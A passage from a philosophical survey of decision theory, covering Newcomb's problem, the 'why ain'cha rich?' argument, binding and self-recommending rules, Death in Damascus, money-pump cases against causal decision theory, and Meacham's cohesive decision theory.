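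The evidential decision theorist can also avoid her loss here by binding herself. Before she hears any announcement, she prefers betting on the Yankees, so she will bind herself to do so in every game if she can. She then does as well as the causal decision theorist, and the Binding Principle excuses her loss when she can't.

### A prediction made before birth

Causal decision theorists can sometimes use the same excuse. In the two-day version of Newcomb's problem, a lock on Monday would have made the causal decision theorist rich, because the predictor hadn't yet made the prediction. Meacham removes this possibility by having the predictor make the prediction before the agent is born, so she can never influence it. She sees nothing to gain from a lock that makes her take one box, so she takes both and gets $1,000.

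The evidential decision theorist isn't troubled by the early prediction. Taking one box, or locking herself into taking it, is still good evidence that the predictor put a million dollars in it. These are the typical results when the predictor is nearly perfect, or infallible in the case of the baseball games:

| | Evidential, can't bind | Evidential, can bind | Causal, can't bind | Causal, can bind |
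|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, prediction before birth | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Transparent boxes, prediction before birth | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ten baseball games | −$7 | +$7 | +$7 | +$7 |

The evidential decision theorist gets poor results only when she can't bind herself. The causal decision theorist gets $1,000 from Newcomb's boxes whether or not she can bind herself, so the Binding Principle doesn't excuse her.

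According to Meacham, the transparent boxes and the baseball games are good replies to the "why ain'cha rich?" argument only if the Binding Principle is false. If the principle is true, causal decision theorists can still consistently say that the predictor rewards irrationality, but they can't use these cases to show that the argument applies equally to both theories.

In 2008 Arntzenius used both cases to dismiss the argument, but the excuse he helped offer in 2004 would disqualify them.

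### Knowing the contents from the start

Even an evidential decision theorist who can bind herself must do so before she learns what is in the boxes. Meacham considers an agent who never has that chance, because her initial credences already include certainty about the contents. If she has always known that the opaque box is empty, for example, she will take both boxes and get $1,000, just like the causal decision theorist.

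Meacham denies that the "why ain'cha rich?" argument applies to an agent who has always been certain that the box is empty, since she never expected to get rich by taking it. He thinks the argument has force when an agent expects ahead of time that she will end up richer if she does one thing, and then does another. The evidential decision theorist who will see transparent boxes does this, since she expects dedicated one-boxers to be richer.

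A critic could measure the agent's prospects by objective chances instead. Suppose the predictor uses a chance process that succeeds 99.9% of the time. Calculated from the chances, the expected payoff is $999,000 for a dedicated one-boxer and only $2,000 for a two-boxer. Meacham replies that if the agent doesn't know these chances, the critic is taking advantage of her ignorance. If she does know them, her credences violate something like the Principal Principle, which says roughly that an agent's credence in an outcome should match what she takes its chance to be. Her low expected payoff by the chances is then unsurprising.

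The second half of this reply is questionable. Someone who has seen a coin land heads can be certain of heads even though the chance was one half, because she has better information. Meacham's agent would have the same defence if her inborn certainty counted as information, but credences she has before any evidence don't obviously count as information.

Meacham's account of the argument's force also raises a difficulty, because it requires a causal decision theorist to expect to be richer if she takes one box. She agrees that one-boxers are richer, and that learning she was about to take one box would be excellent news. But she believes that, whatever is in the boxes, she would get $1,000 less by taking one than by taking both. The account therefore applies to her only when "if" is read in the evidential sense, and she thinks the causal sense is the one that matters for choice.

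### Objections to the baseball case

In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (2011), Ahmed and Price argue that the baseball case is subtly incoherent and so doesn't show what Arntzenius needs. They draw on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that her acts affect the past. Something is clearly odd about the case. Suppose the Yankees are going to win, and the predictor has announced that the agent will lose her bet. The announcement can be true only if she bets on the Red Sox, but nothing in the story stops her from betting on the Yankees.

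They also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets, and Wells gives a similar criticism in detail. When the evidential decision theorist chooses, she has already heard the announcement. People who bet on the Red Sox do better both among those who hear that they will win and among those who hear that they will lose. Before the announcement, betting on the Yankees does better, but evidential decision theory also favours it then. She doesn't favour the bet she expects to do worse at either time. Arntzenius takes the choice she would make after the announcement and judges it by the averages from before it.

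The causal decision theorist may not do any better. Suppose she knows that she always bets on the Yankees, and the predictor tells her that she will lose. She can infer that the Red Sox will win, which gives her a reason to bet on them. In general, after she hears that she will lose, betting on the Yankees looks better to her only if she is more than two-thirds confident that she will bet on the Red Sox. Arntzenius avoids this problem by assuming that she has no credences about which bet she will make. Wells thinks that a causal decision theorist who knows how she reasons would pay a small fee to silence the predictor, just as an evidential decision theorist would.

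If these objections are right, the baseball case isn't a problem for evidential decision theorists, so they don't need the Binding Principle to deal with it.

### Did everyone have the same opportunity?

Wells has a different answer on behalf of causal decision theorists. He imagines an observer who puts a million dollars in the opaque box if the player has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people, who know their own eye colour, mostly take one box, and everyone else mostly takes both. The one-boxers will be far richer, but only because they have blue eyes, and each of them gave up $1,000 without gaining anything by it.

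Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans the player's brain for a feature that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. On Wells's view, one-boxers are rich because people with the feature usually get the opportunity to win a million dollars. Two-boxers rarely get that opportunity, so their poverty isn't evidence that they chose badly.

This improves on saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, because it explains that wealth *is* a sign of good choices when everyone has the same opportunities. But the two sides can disagree about what having the same opportunities requires. A fair comparison should hold fixed whatever the player's choice makes no difference to. On the causal reading of "makes a difference", the contents of the box should be held fixed, and two-boxers then do better by $1,000. On the evidential reading, the contents should be allowed to vary with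 the choice, since the choice is evidence about them, and one-boxers do far better. Accepting either standard of fairness therefore means already accepting much of what the other side denies.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the claim about opportunity with an example from the debate about free will. In a Frankfurt case, a man does something of his own accord while someone else stands ready to make him do it if he shows any sign of doing otherwise. Many philosophers say he had no opportunity to do otherwise, although nobody interfered. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't also defend two-boxers by saying they never had an opportunity to get more than $1,000.

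Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops a new causal theory on which agents show their rationality by creating wealth over the long run, not merely by having it. A one-boxer may leave with a million dollars, but her choice didn't put it in the box.

### A fair coin and a light

Wells also tries to construct a case with equal opportunities in which evidential decision theorists do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Obviously, she should take it for free.

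A predictor then guesses whether she will pay, and controls a light. If the box contains the cheque and the predictor guessed that she will take it for free, the predictor turns the light on. If it contains the bill and the predictor guessed that she will pay, the predictor leaves the light off. Otherwise, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on. The player sees the light before she chooses, unless she pays $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

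If the predictor is perfectly reliable, the evidential expected values are:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Before she sees the light | −$2,000 | +$1,000 |
| The light is on | +$3,000 | about +$2,667 |
| The light is off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Suppose the light is on. If she is going to pay, the box must contain the cheque, because otherwise the light would be off. If she is going to take the box for free, there is a one in three chance that it contains the bill, so paying is better news. Paying is also better news when the light is off, because taking the box for free would then mean that it certainly contains the bill.

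So an evidential decision theorist who sees the light will pay $3,000 for something she could have had for free. She foresees this, pays the $2,000 fee instead, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average. Both had the same chances in the coin toss, so Wells concludes that the evidential decision theorist is poorer because her theory is wrong.

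If the evidential decision theorist could commit herself to saving the fee and then taking the box for free, she would do so and gain $1,000 on average, as the causal decision theorist does. Wells rejects the excuse that she can't bind herself, partly for Meacham's reason that adding the ability to bind changes the decision problem. He also argues that this inability can't explain why evidential decision theorists do worse than causal ones, because neither group can bind itself.

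An evidential decision theorist could answer that the inability to commit may harm one group of agents and not another, even if both share it. But then the explanation of the loss must also mention the decision theories that distinguish the groups. "Ought implies can" doesn't excuse her either, because agents who follow causal decision theory avoid the loss without committing themselves in advance.

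*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, a reply to Wells, denies that he has described any decision problem in which his claim is true. It distinguishes four problems his example could involve and argues that evidential decision theorists do at least as well as causal ones in each.

The loss is certainly unusual. The evidential decision theorist pays the fee and then takes the box for free. A causal decision theorist who was sure that she would pay $3,000 after seeing the light would make the same two choices. The two theories disagree only about what to do after seeing the light, which the evidential decision theorist never sees. Her theory leaves her worse off because of a choice that she pays to avoid, much as the causal decision theorist in the two-day Newcomb case took $50,000 because of what she would have done on Tuesday.

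Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, describes another series of choices in which evidential decision theorists predictably do worse. He concludes, more modestly than Wells, that for almost any two theories there are cases in which one does better on average, so the one-boxers' higher returns in Newcomb's problem don't show much.

### Taking both boxes without causal decision theory

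A person can think two-boxing is right without accepting causal decision theory. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the usual argument for two-boxing, which relies on the principle that an agent should never choose an option if she knows that another would be better under every state of affairs she can't influence.

Spencer and Wells describe a predictor called the Frustrater. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the Frustrater predicted that she would take A, B contains $100 and A is empty. If it predicted B, A contains $100 and B is empty. If it predicted the envelope, each box contains $50. Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope.

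Causal decision theory never permits her to take the envelope. The two boxes contain $100 between them whatever the prediction was, so at least one of them always has an expected value of at least $50. But anyone who takes a box will probably find it empty. On the evidential theory she should take the envelope, because choosing either box is strong evidence that the money is in the other one.

Spencer and Wells base two-boxing on a principle about which facts can guide a choice. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows taking both boxes would get her more than taking one. In the Frustrater's game, she knows at least one box would get her more than the envelope, but she can't tell which, so this knowledge can't guide her.

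The Frustrater's game is also a problem for the reply about unequal opportunities. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers can say that they rarely get the chance to win a million dollars. But in the Frustrater's game, people who take a box could usually have won $100, whereas people who take the envelope could usually have won at most $50. Causal decision theorists take a box, so they usually win nothing despite having had the better opportunity.

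Binding herself wouldn't help if the Frustrater had made the prediction before she was born. Locking herself into taking the envelope would still be worth only $40, and locking herself into taking one of the boxes at least $50.

### How much depends on the Binding Principle?

So even if Wells is right about Newcomb's problem, the Binding Principle favours evidential decision theory. It excuses the evidential decision theorist's loss in the game with the light, because binding would prevent that loss, but not the causal decision theorist's loss in the Frustrater's game. If the principle is false, both losses count, and neither theory clearly has the advantage.

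The asymmetry arises because, as Wells points out, the expected return on an option, as the "why ain'cha rich?" argument measures it, is its evidential expected value. An evidential decision theorist who can bind herself before she knows too much will choose the strategy that scores best on that measure, so she is almost guaranteed not to be poorer than she could have expected to be. A causal decision theorist who can bind herself chooses the strategy with the best expected effects, which may score badly when she can no longer influence the prediction. Because the Binding Principle excuses every loss that binding would prevent, it in effect compares the two theories at the moment when evidential decision theory does best by this measure.

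An evidential decision theorist doesn't need the principle in the transparent-box case. Once she sees that the box is empty, taking both boxes gets her more than taking one, by both evidential and causal standards. She can say that it would be unfair to compare her with people who saw a million dollars. But this doesn't answer the complaint that, before she looked, she would rather have been a person who takes one box whatever she sees. To answer that complaint she needs the excuse about binding, and Meacham's objections to that excuse apply to her as much as to Eve.

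## Must a theory recommend itself and settle on a choice?

An evidential decision theorist who is about to see inside Newcomb's transparent boxes would rather be someone who takes one box whatever she sees. By her own theory's standards, people who follow a different rule have better prospects. Meacham counts this as another objection to standard decision theory. He also discusses the complaint that followers of causal decision theory, in particular, can't settle on a choice in some situations.

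### Theories that recommend themselves

The philosopher Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a rule for a series of decisions is itself a decision, so one can apply a decision rule to it. The rule will sometimes rank a rival above itself. Meacham makes this precise by comparing strategies, which assign an act to every decision an agent might face. For an agent with given credences and utilities, a rule is *self-recommending* if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those the rule ranks highest.

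A rule can fail this test for innocent reasons. Meacham gives three examples:

- **Faulty updating:** An agent knows that a coin landed heads but will have forgotten by the time she can bet on it. Always betting on heads now looks better to her than maximising expected utility with the credences she will have then.
- **Changing values:** An agent cares only about the happiness of sentient beings but expects to care only about money later. By her present values, she would do better to promote happiness all her life than to maximise her later utilities.
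- **Expected lapses:** An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she would start drinking if she went. Evidential decision theory tells her to stay at home, yet it ranks the strategy of going and not drinking higher, because ranking strategies ignores the chance that she will fail to carry one out.

Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update by conditionalization, to keep the same utilities, and almost certainly never to depart from the rule. Both standard theories still fail the test. An evidential decision theorist takes both transparent boxes, even though, before she looks, her theory ranks taking only one box, whatever she sees, far higher. Causal decision theory leads Eve to eat the whole apple, even though it ranks stopping after 100 pieces far higher.

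The causal theory can also fail when there are only two decisions. On Monday in the two-day Newcomb problem, its followers go home with $50,000, even though the theory ranks entering the game and taking one box, worth $990,000, above going home.

Binding removes these failures, because each agent can commit to a strategy that her own theory ranks among the best. So by the Binding Principle, the failures don't count against either theory.

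Even without that principle, it isn't obvious how much these failures should count. A supporter of standard theory can again say that the most useful rule to adopt need not be the correct account of rational choice. Meacham claims only that the failures give some reason to look for another rule.

Passing the test doesn't prove much either, because each theory is evaluated by its own standard. If the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born, causal decision theory ranks two-boxing strategies highest, and its followers take both boxes. The theory therefore recommends itself, even though its followers leave with $1,000.

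### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

Schwarz draws a related distinction between two ways a plan can be rational. A plan is *rationally choosable* if it would be rational for the agent to pick it if she were choosing among whole plans. It is *rationally implementable* if she could rationally follow it at each step. On standard theory, Eve's plan to stop after a million pieces is choosable but not implementable.

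One might expect the two to coincide in short, finite problems where the agent's values are stable and she learns nothing unexpected. In the blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz discusses an apparent counterexample from Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. An agent faces Newcomb's problem with an empty transparent box and an opaque box that holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take only that box. After choosing, but before she sees what she has won, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. These are her total winnings:

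| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The agent trusts the predictor, so she will bet "right" whichever boxes she has taken. But whatever the predictor expected, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking one and betting "right", and taking one box and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking both and betting "right". Ahmed argues that two-boxers cannot consistently accept the agent's series of choices. They take both boxes because they know that taking one would leave them worse off, and the same reasoning seems to count against the series.

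Schwarz replies that an agent should make the most of what she controls, and at each stage she controls only her present choice. Two prisoners who both confess would have been better off if they had both stayed silent, but neither could bring that about alone. Likewise, the agent should treat her later bet as she would another person's choice.

Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* gives the agent one more option at the first stage, which is to toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can infallibly foresee that she will toss it, but not how it will land.

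Suppose she has to choose a whole plan at once. She can't settle on taking one box and betting "right", because if she intended to do that, she could infer that the opaque box held $100, and taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would then look $50 better. Tossing the coin and betting "wrong" is the only plan that no other plan beats once she intends it, and it is worth $75 on average.

If she makes the choices one at a time, she can intend to take one box, knowing that she will then bet "right" and get $125 in total. Taking both boxes would get her only $25, because she would still bet "right". Schwarz favours a "best-equilibrium" version of causal decision theory, on which an agent should consider the options that would still look best if she were going to choose them, and take the best of those. This version requires her to take one box, so she can't rationally toss the coin as planned,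 even though that plan was the only one she could rationally choose. A more permissive version allows any option that still looks best once she intends it, so she may toss the coin.

Schwarz concludes that an agent who could bind her later choice shouldn't do so. Merely having that power seems to hurt her. If she intended to take one box, locking herself into taking both and betting "wrong" would look worth $175, so she could not keep the intention. She would have to fall back on the coin and expect $50 less. This doesn't refute Arntzenius and colleagues, who say only that binding helps in certain circumstances, but it shows that being unable to bind oneself can be an advantage, even for an agent who follows standard theory.

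A commenter on the post describes a case where binding does help. An agent picks box A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange A for B, B for C, or C for A. A predictor has guessed which box she will end up with and left it empty. The next box in the cycle contains $100, and the remaining one contains a bill that charges her $100. Suppose she picks A. Whether the predictor expected her to end up with A or with B, B is worth $100 more than A, so she pays $60 to switch. She ends up with an empty box that she could have picked for free at the start. If she could commit to keeping her first box, she would save the $60. Schwarz replies that the details depend on whether the predictor can foresee how she will resolve her indecision about the first choice, but he admits that the case is worrying.

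### Death in Damascus

In the best-known unstable decision, from Gibbard and Harper, a man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, knowing that Death's appointment book very probably names the city he will choose.

A decision is unstable if, whichever act the agent assumes she will choose, another act has higher expected utility on that assumption. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, gives survival a utility of 100 and death 0. If the man is, say, 80% confident that Death will be in Aleppo, the causal theory values staying in Damascus at 80 and leaving at 20. But as he becomes inclined to stay, he gains evidence that the book says Damascus, and Aleppo starts to look better.

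Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, denies that this is a difficulty for causal decision theory. A rational choice should rest on all the agent's relevant beliefs at the time, including what she has learned from her own deliberation. So the man should keep recalculating. Under plausible assumptions, he will end up 50% confident of each city, both options will be worth 50, and he can pick either. Gibbard and Harper likewise attributed the strangeness to the case rather than the theory.

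Another complaint, from Weirich and the philosopher Reed Richter, is that a rational person in this position should be allowed to know what he will do before he does it, which the causal theory rules out. Schwarz points out that the person is less likely to remain perfectly undecided if Death can foresee how his indecision will end. In the blog post *Dicing with death*, Schwarz suggests that decision theory may not recommend any choice when deliberation has no rational stopping point.

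None of this makes the causal decision theorist perform worse. He goes to one city or the other and very probably dies there, as he would under any rule. If the book is infallible, the evidential theory assigns both cities a value of 0, so it is also indifferent between them. The causal theory's value of 50 is much too high, but this does no harm because the error is the same for both cities.

Binding doesn't help either, because the man makes only one decision. Locking himself into going to Aleppo is no better than going there. So anyone who thinks this instability is a defect can't dismiss it by appealing to the Binding Principle.

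### Four hours in the desert

Instability becomes costly when the man has to keep choosing. Meacham describes a version suggested by Richter:

1. The man is halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left until nightfall. If he is still outside at nightfall, jackals will eat him, which is a much worse death. He is also tired, hungry and thirsty.
2. He sets off for Aleppo. With each step he becomes more confident that he will end up there, and therefore that Death will be there.
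3. When Damascus looks safer, he turns round, and the same thing happens in the other direction.
4. After four hours, he has only just enough time to reach a city, so he goes to the nearer one.

He can foresee all of this. A man who picked a city and kept walking would be no more likely to meet Death, and would have the four hours free. Some rules therefore do better here than causal decision theory without requiring the agent to bind himself, so we can't defend the theory in this case by appealing to "ought implies can".

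The man's growing confidence that he will reach Aleppo may seem odd if he knows that he will turn back. But without it, he would have no reason to turn back and would reach Aleppo. Meacham avoids the puzzle by supposing that after each step the man may involuntarily take more steps in random directions. Being closer to Aleppo then makes him more likely to end up there, whatever he intends.

If the man could bind himself, he would choose a city and commit to walking there. His choice of which city to commit to would be as unstable as the original decision, but he would have to make it only once. Under the Binding Principle, the four lost hours therefore don't count against causal decision theory, but they do if Meacham is right to reject the principle.

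### An offer that causal decision theorists accept

The optimism of agents who follow the causal theory can also cost them money when they have a safe alternative. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and he has no way of randomising that she can't predict.

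If he buys a box for $1, there is a 25% chance that it contains $3, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. Evidential decision theory recommends not buying a box, which costs him nothing.

Under the causal theory, he should buy a box. The seller has left at most one box empty, so the buyer's credences that each box contains money must add up to at least 1. For at least one box, then, his credence is 0.5 or higher, and the causal expected value of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box he bought is probably empty.

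Armendt's advice to keep deliberating doesn't help the buyer. If he leans towards one box, the other looks better, but when he is evenly divided between them, each still looks 50 cents better than buying nothing.

The offer resembles the Frustrater's game, in which causal decision theorists turn down a safe $40, but here the buyer loses money he already had, and the seller gains it. A seller who can predict causal decision theorists has a reason to look for them, so this case is harder than Newcomb's problem to dismiss as one that nobody is likely to face.

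Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. He knows that he would buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He loses $0.20 for certain, when he could have kept it by refusing both offers. An evidential decision theorist would also pay on Monday if he expected to follow the causal theory on Tuesday.

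Oesterheld and Conitzer are right that the buyer would avoid this sure loss if he could commit himself on Monday, but he would commit to buying a box. The seller has already filled the boxes by then, so the causal theory still values one of them at 50 cents or more. He would then replace a certain loss of 20 cents with an average loss of 25. To do better, he would need to commit before Sunday, while he could still influence the prediction. So the Binding Principle may excuse the sure loss in the two-step version, but not the average loss in the original offer.

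### Replies to the offer

The seller can profit by predicting only slightly better than chance which box a causal decision theorist will buy, which weakens the objection that nobody can predict him well enough. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts in $2.10 instead of $3. At least one box then seems to him to be worth 5 cents more than it costs, but he loses about 5.5 cents on average. Many people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who had the source code of a deterministic computer program could predict its choices perfectly.

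A buyer who picked a box by tossing an unpredictable coin would gain 50 cents on average. However, causal decision theory never requires him to toss the coin, because tossing it can't look better than buying whichever box he currently prefers. The seller could also watch him and empty both boxes if he tossed the coin.

William Harper proposed restricting the causal theory to *ratifiable* options, those that still look best on the assumption that one will choose them. Weirich points out in *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility* that this proposal requires randomised choices to be freely available. Without them, none of the buyer's options is ratifiable. If he expects to buy one box, the other looks better, and if he expects to buy nothing, both boxes probably contain $3, so buying one looks better. Armendt defends the causal theory but warns against "solving" a decision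 problem by adding options to it, which is close to Meacham's objection to the Binding Principle.

One can also defend the buyer's change of view between Monday and Tuesday by comparing it to Newcomb's problem. There, causal decision theorists reasonably change their minds about one-boxing once they can no longer influence the prediction, and evidential decision theorists do so once they see inside transparent boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that no comparable change occurs between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer's view changes only because the causal theory treats a present choice differently from a future one. Schwarz could accept this and say the theory is right to treat them differently, because the buyer controls only his present choice. That would justify paying the 20 cents on Monday, given what he will do on Tuesday, but it doesn't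 explain why buying a box on Tuesday is a good idea.

Solomon defends causal decision theorists in a different way, by suggesting that people who take the envelope in the Frustrater's game may simply dislike risk. Suppose an agent weighs risks as Buchak's Rhoda does and is 50% confident that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 25% confident of each box. Each box is then worth 31.25 to her, so she takes the envelope, which is worth 40. Solomon acknowledges that she would prefer a box if she were confident enough that the Frustrater had predicted the envelope.

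The same difficulty arises with Oesterheld and Conitzer's offer. If Rhoda is 50% confident that each box contains $3, she values buying one at 0.5² × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 and refuses. But if she expects to refuse, she should be at least 75% confident that each box contains money. Buying one is then worth at least 0.75² × $3 − $1, or about 69 cents, so her refusal isn't stable.

Oesterheld and Conitzer say that many other modifications of causal decision theory are worth considering, such as dropping precise credences. The buyer could consider several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He would then buy nothing, but he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that gets him $1,000 more on every distribution. He would avoid the loss without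 binding himself or randomising, but he would no longer be following standard decision theory, which requires him to maximise expected utility using a single set of credences.

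## Which rules avoid disaster without binding, and at what price?

Eve, Gretel and the evidential decision theorist who is about to look into transparent boxes would each bind themselves to a strategy if they could. Meacham's cohesive decision theory lets them follow that strategy without being bound. Other rules work similarly. The philosophers Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman give weight to an agent's earlier plans. Updateless and functional decision theory, developed mostly outside academic philosophy, require her to do what she would have committed herself to. All of these rules sometimes require an agent to choose an act when she can see that another would get her more.

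### Cohesive decision theory

Standard theory evaluates the acts available now by the agent's present credences and utilities. Cohesive theory evaluates whole strategies by the credences and utilities she started with. Meacham defines the cohesive expected utility of a strategy as

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w), summed over all worlds w

Here *CS* is the proposition that the agent follows a certain strategy in every decision she faces, *ic* stands for her initial credences and *iu* for her initial utilities. As before, one can interpret the term with the colon evidentially or causally. The agent finds a strategy with the highest cohesive expected utility and performs the act it assigns to her current decision.

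In the example of Gretel's two bets on the dart, accepting only the first is the best strategy by her initial credences, since accepting both is certain to lose her $1. Cohesive theory therefore requires her to refuse the second bet, even though she expects to gain 33 cents from it when it is offered.

She can still act on what she has learned. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who expects to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, then tastes both and finds she prefers hummus. He suggests that a theory judging choices by her earlier credences would have her choose avocado. The researcher Abram Demski replies that the best strategy, even by her earlier credences, is to choose whichever she turns out to prefer. Meacham likewise says of his own rule that a strategy can assign different acts to decisions in which the agent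 has different credences.

An agent may not know what her initial credences were, and her values may have changed. Meacham's second version of the formula allows for both:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

For each set of credences she might have started with, she calculates how good the strategy would be by her *present* utilities. She then averages the results, weighting each by her present credence that she started with that set. Like standard theory, this version depends only on her present credences, present utilities and available acts.

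Using present utilities is sometimes clearly better. Verbeek describes Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls "yucky" but expects to feel differently in a few years. If he had to keep using his initial utilities, he would still have to avoid girls at 16. But Parfit's nobleman does worse using present utilities. At 60 he evaluates strategies by his new right-wing values and makes the donation that cancels his earlier one. If he still used his initial utilities at 60, he would donate only once.

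### Permission to stop

Cohesive theory permits Eve to stop eating the apple but doesn't require her to. No strategy is best, so she may follow any that falls within Meacham's tiny margin of the upper limit. If the margin is one billionth, she must accept each of the first 29 pieces, because refusing any of them would leave her further than that below the limit. Once she has taken the first 30, she may refuse all the rest.

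She may also take piece 31, because stopping after 31 pieces is another acceptable strategy. She can then justify taking piece 32 by the strategy of stopping after 32, and so on. If she does this every time, she will lose the Garden without breaking the rule. Meacham claims only that his rule doesn't *require* choices that lead to ruin.

Meacham's rule doesn't include a convention for choosing among acceptable strategies, but adding one would solve this problem. For example, Eve could always follow the acceptable strategy that stops soonest. She would then refuse every piece after the thirtieth without having to remember a plan, because the same calculation would give the same answer each time.

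The causal version of the rule also helps the man who walks back and forth between Damascus and Aleppo. He keeps evaluating every route by his initial credences about where Death will be, so getting closer to Aleppo doesn't give him a reason to turn round.

### Walking away from $1,000

With transparent boxes, the rule's advice depends on exactly what the predictor predicts. In Meacham's version, the predictor puts a million dollars in the first box if she expects the agent to take only that box. If someone would take only the first box when it is full but both when it is empty, either prediction would turn out correct. Meacham assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty for such people.

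Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a predictor who considers only what the agent would do *on seeing a full box*, and fills it if she expects the agent to take it alone. If both predictors are right 99% of the time, these are the expected winnings by the evidential version of cohesive theory:

| Strategy | Meacham's predictor | Yudkowsky and Soares's predictor |
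|---|---|---|
| Take only the first box, whatever it contains | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both, whatever the first contains | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Take only the first if it is full, both if it is empty | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both if the first is full, only the first if it is empty | Not allowed to play | $10,010 |

With Meacham's predictor, the agent should take only the first box whatever she sees. One time in a hundred that box will be empty, and she must still take only that box and get nothing, although she can see $1,000 in the other one. With the other predictor, she can take the $1,000 when the first box is empty, because what she would do in that case doesn't affect whether the predictor fills the box. If she sees the million, she must leave the $1,000 with either predictor.

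The causal version gives this advice only if the agent's strategy can influence the prediction. If the predictor made it before she was born, the box is equally likely to be full whatever her strategy, so on this version she should take both boxes. She then gets $1,000, just as she would by binding herself, so Meacham's claim that his rules escape the "why ain'cha rich?" argument seems to be true only of the evidential versions.

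### Whose initial credences?

The rule's advice also depends on what counts as an agent's initial credences. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to give special authority to the credences she had at the start of her life, and prefers the ones she ought to have if she had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think these are the same for everyone, while subjective Bayesians think they can differ. Dennis Whitcomb suggested a third possibility, the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

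The choice of credences matters for someone who has been certain all her life that the first box is empty. If she uses the credences she was born with, she should take both boxes, and she gets $1,000. If she uses the credences she ought to have without evidence, then under the evidential version she should take only the first box, and she gets nothing.

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences rather than her current ones. He replies that the question is unfair if "reasonable" means "required by standard theory", since standard theory is what's in dispute. If it means "required by cohesive theory", an agent who follows cohesive theory is doing what is reasonable by her current credences. And if the question is why anyone should believe cohesive theory, he answers that it gives intuitively correct advice in cases where standard theory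 doesn't.

This is a fair reply to anyone who simply assumes standard theory. But it makes the argument for the rule depend on intuitions about cases, so cases where the rule's advice seems absurd count against it, just as Eve's ruin counts against standard theory.

Meacham also sketches a rule for coordinating different people. It evaluates *global* strategies, which specify what every possible agent should do, using a single set of credences that everyone ought to have if they had no evidence. Eve's advisers in their separate cubicles could use this rule to stop at the same point if they had a convention for choosing among equally acceptable strategies. The rule requires something like objective Bayesianism, because otherwise the advisers would have to agree on whose credences to use.

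### Following an earlier plan

McClennen's, Gauthier's and Bratman's accounts require an agent to have adopted a plan, or committed herself to one, beforehand. Meacham says that if Eve has planned to stop at a certain point, these accounts can *oblige* her to stop there, whereas his own cohesive theory only permits it. If she never made a plan, they don't oblige her to stop, but cohesive theory still lets her refuse. Its evidential version can also guide someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem after the predictor has filled the boxes, when it is too late to make a useful plan.

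McClennen's resolute chooser carries out her plan because she adopted it. Gauthier adds the condition that she can still expect to do better by carrying it out than if she had never adopted it. Eve meets this condition at piece 1,000,001. If she keeps to her plan, she will have the Garden and nearly all of the apple, whereas without a plan she would have lost the Garden.

Bratman starts from the fact that ordinary people lack the time and information to consider every decision afresh. Verbeek explains how plans help. Someone who plans to attend a conference can decide later which sessions to attend and what to have for breakfast, but the plan already rules out going to a faculty meeting at the same time. She *could* still go to the meeting, but it would be irrational for her to consider it. She also shouldn't reconsider her plan unless something new comes up. Eve knew from the start how much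 piece 1,000,001 would be worth to her, so she learns nothing new when she reaches it and has no occasion to reconsider.

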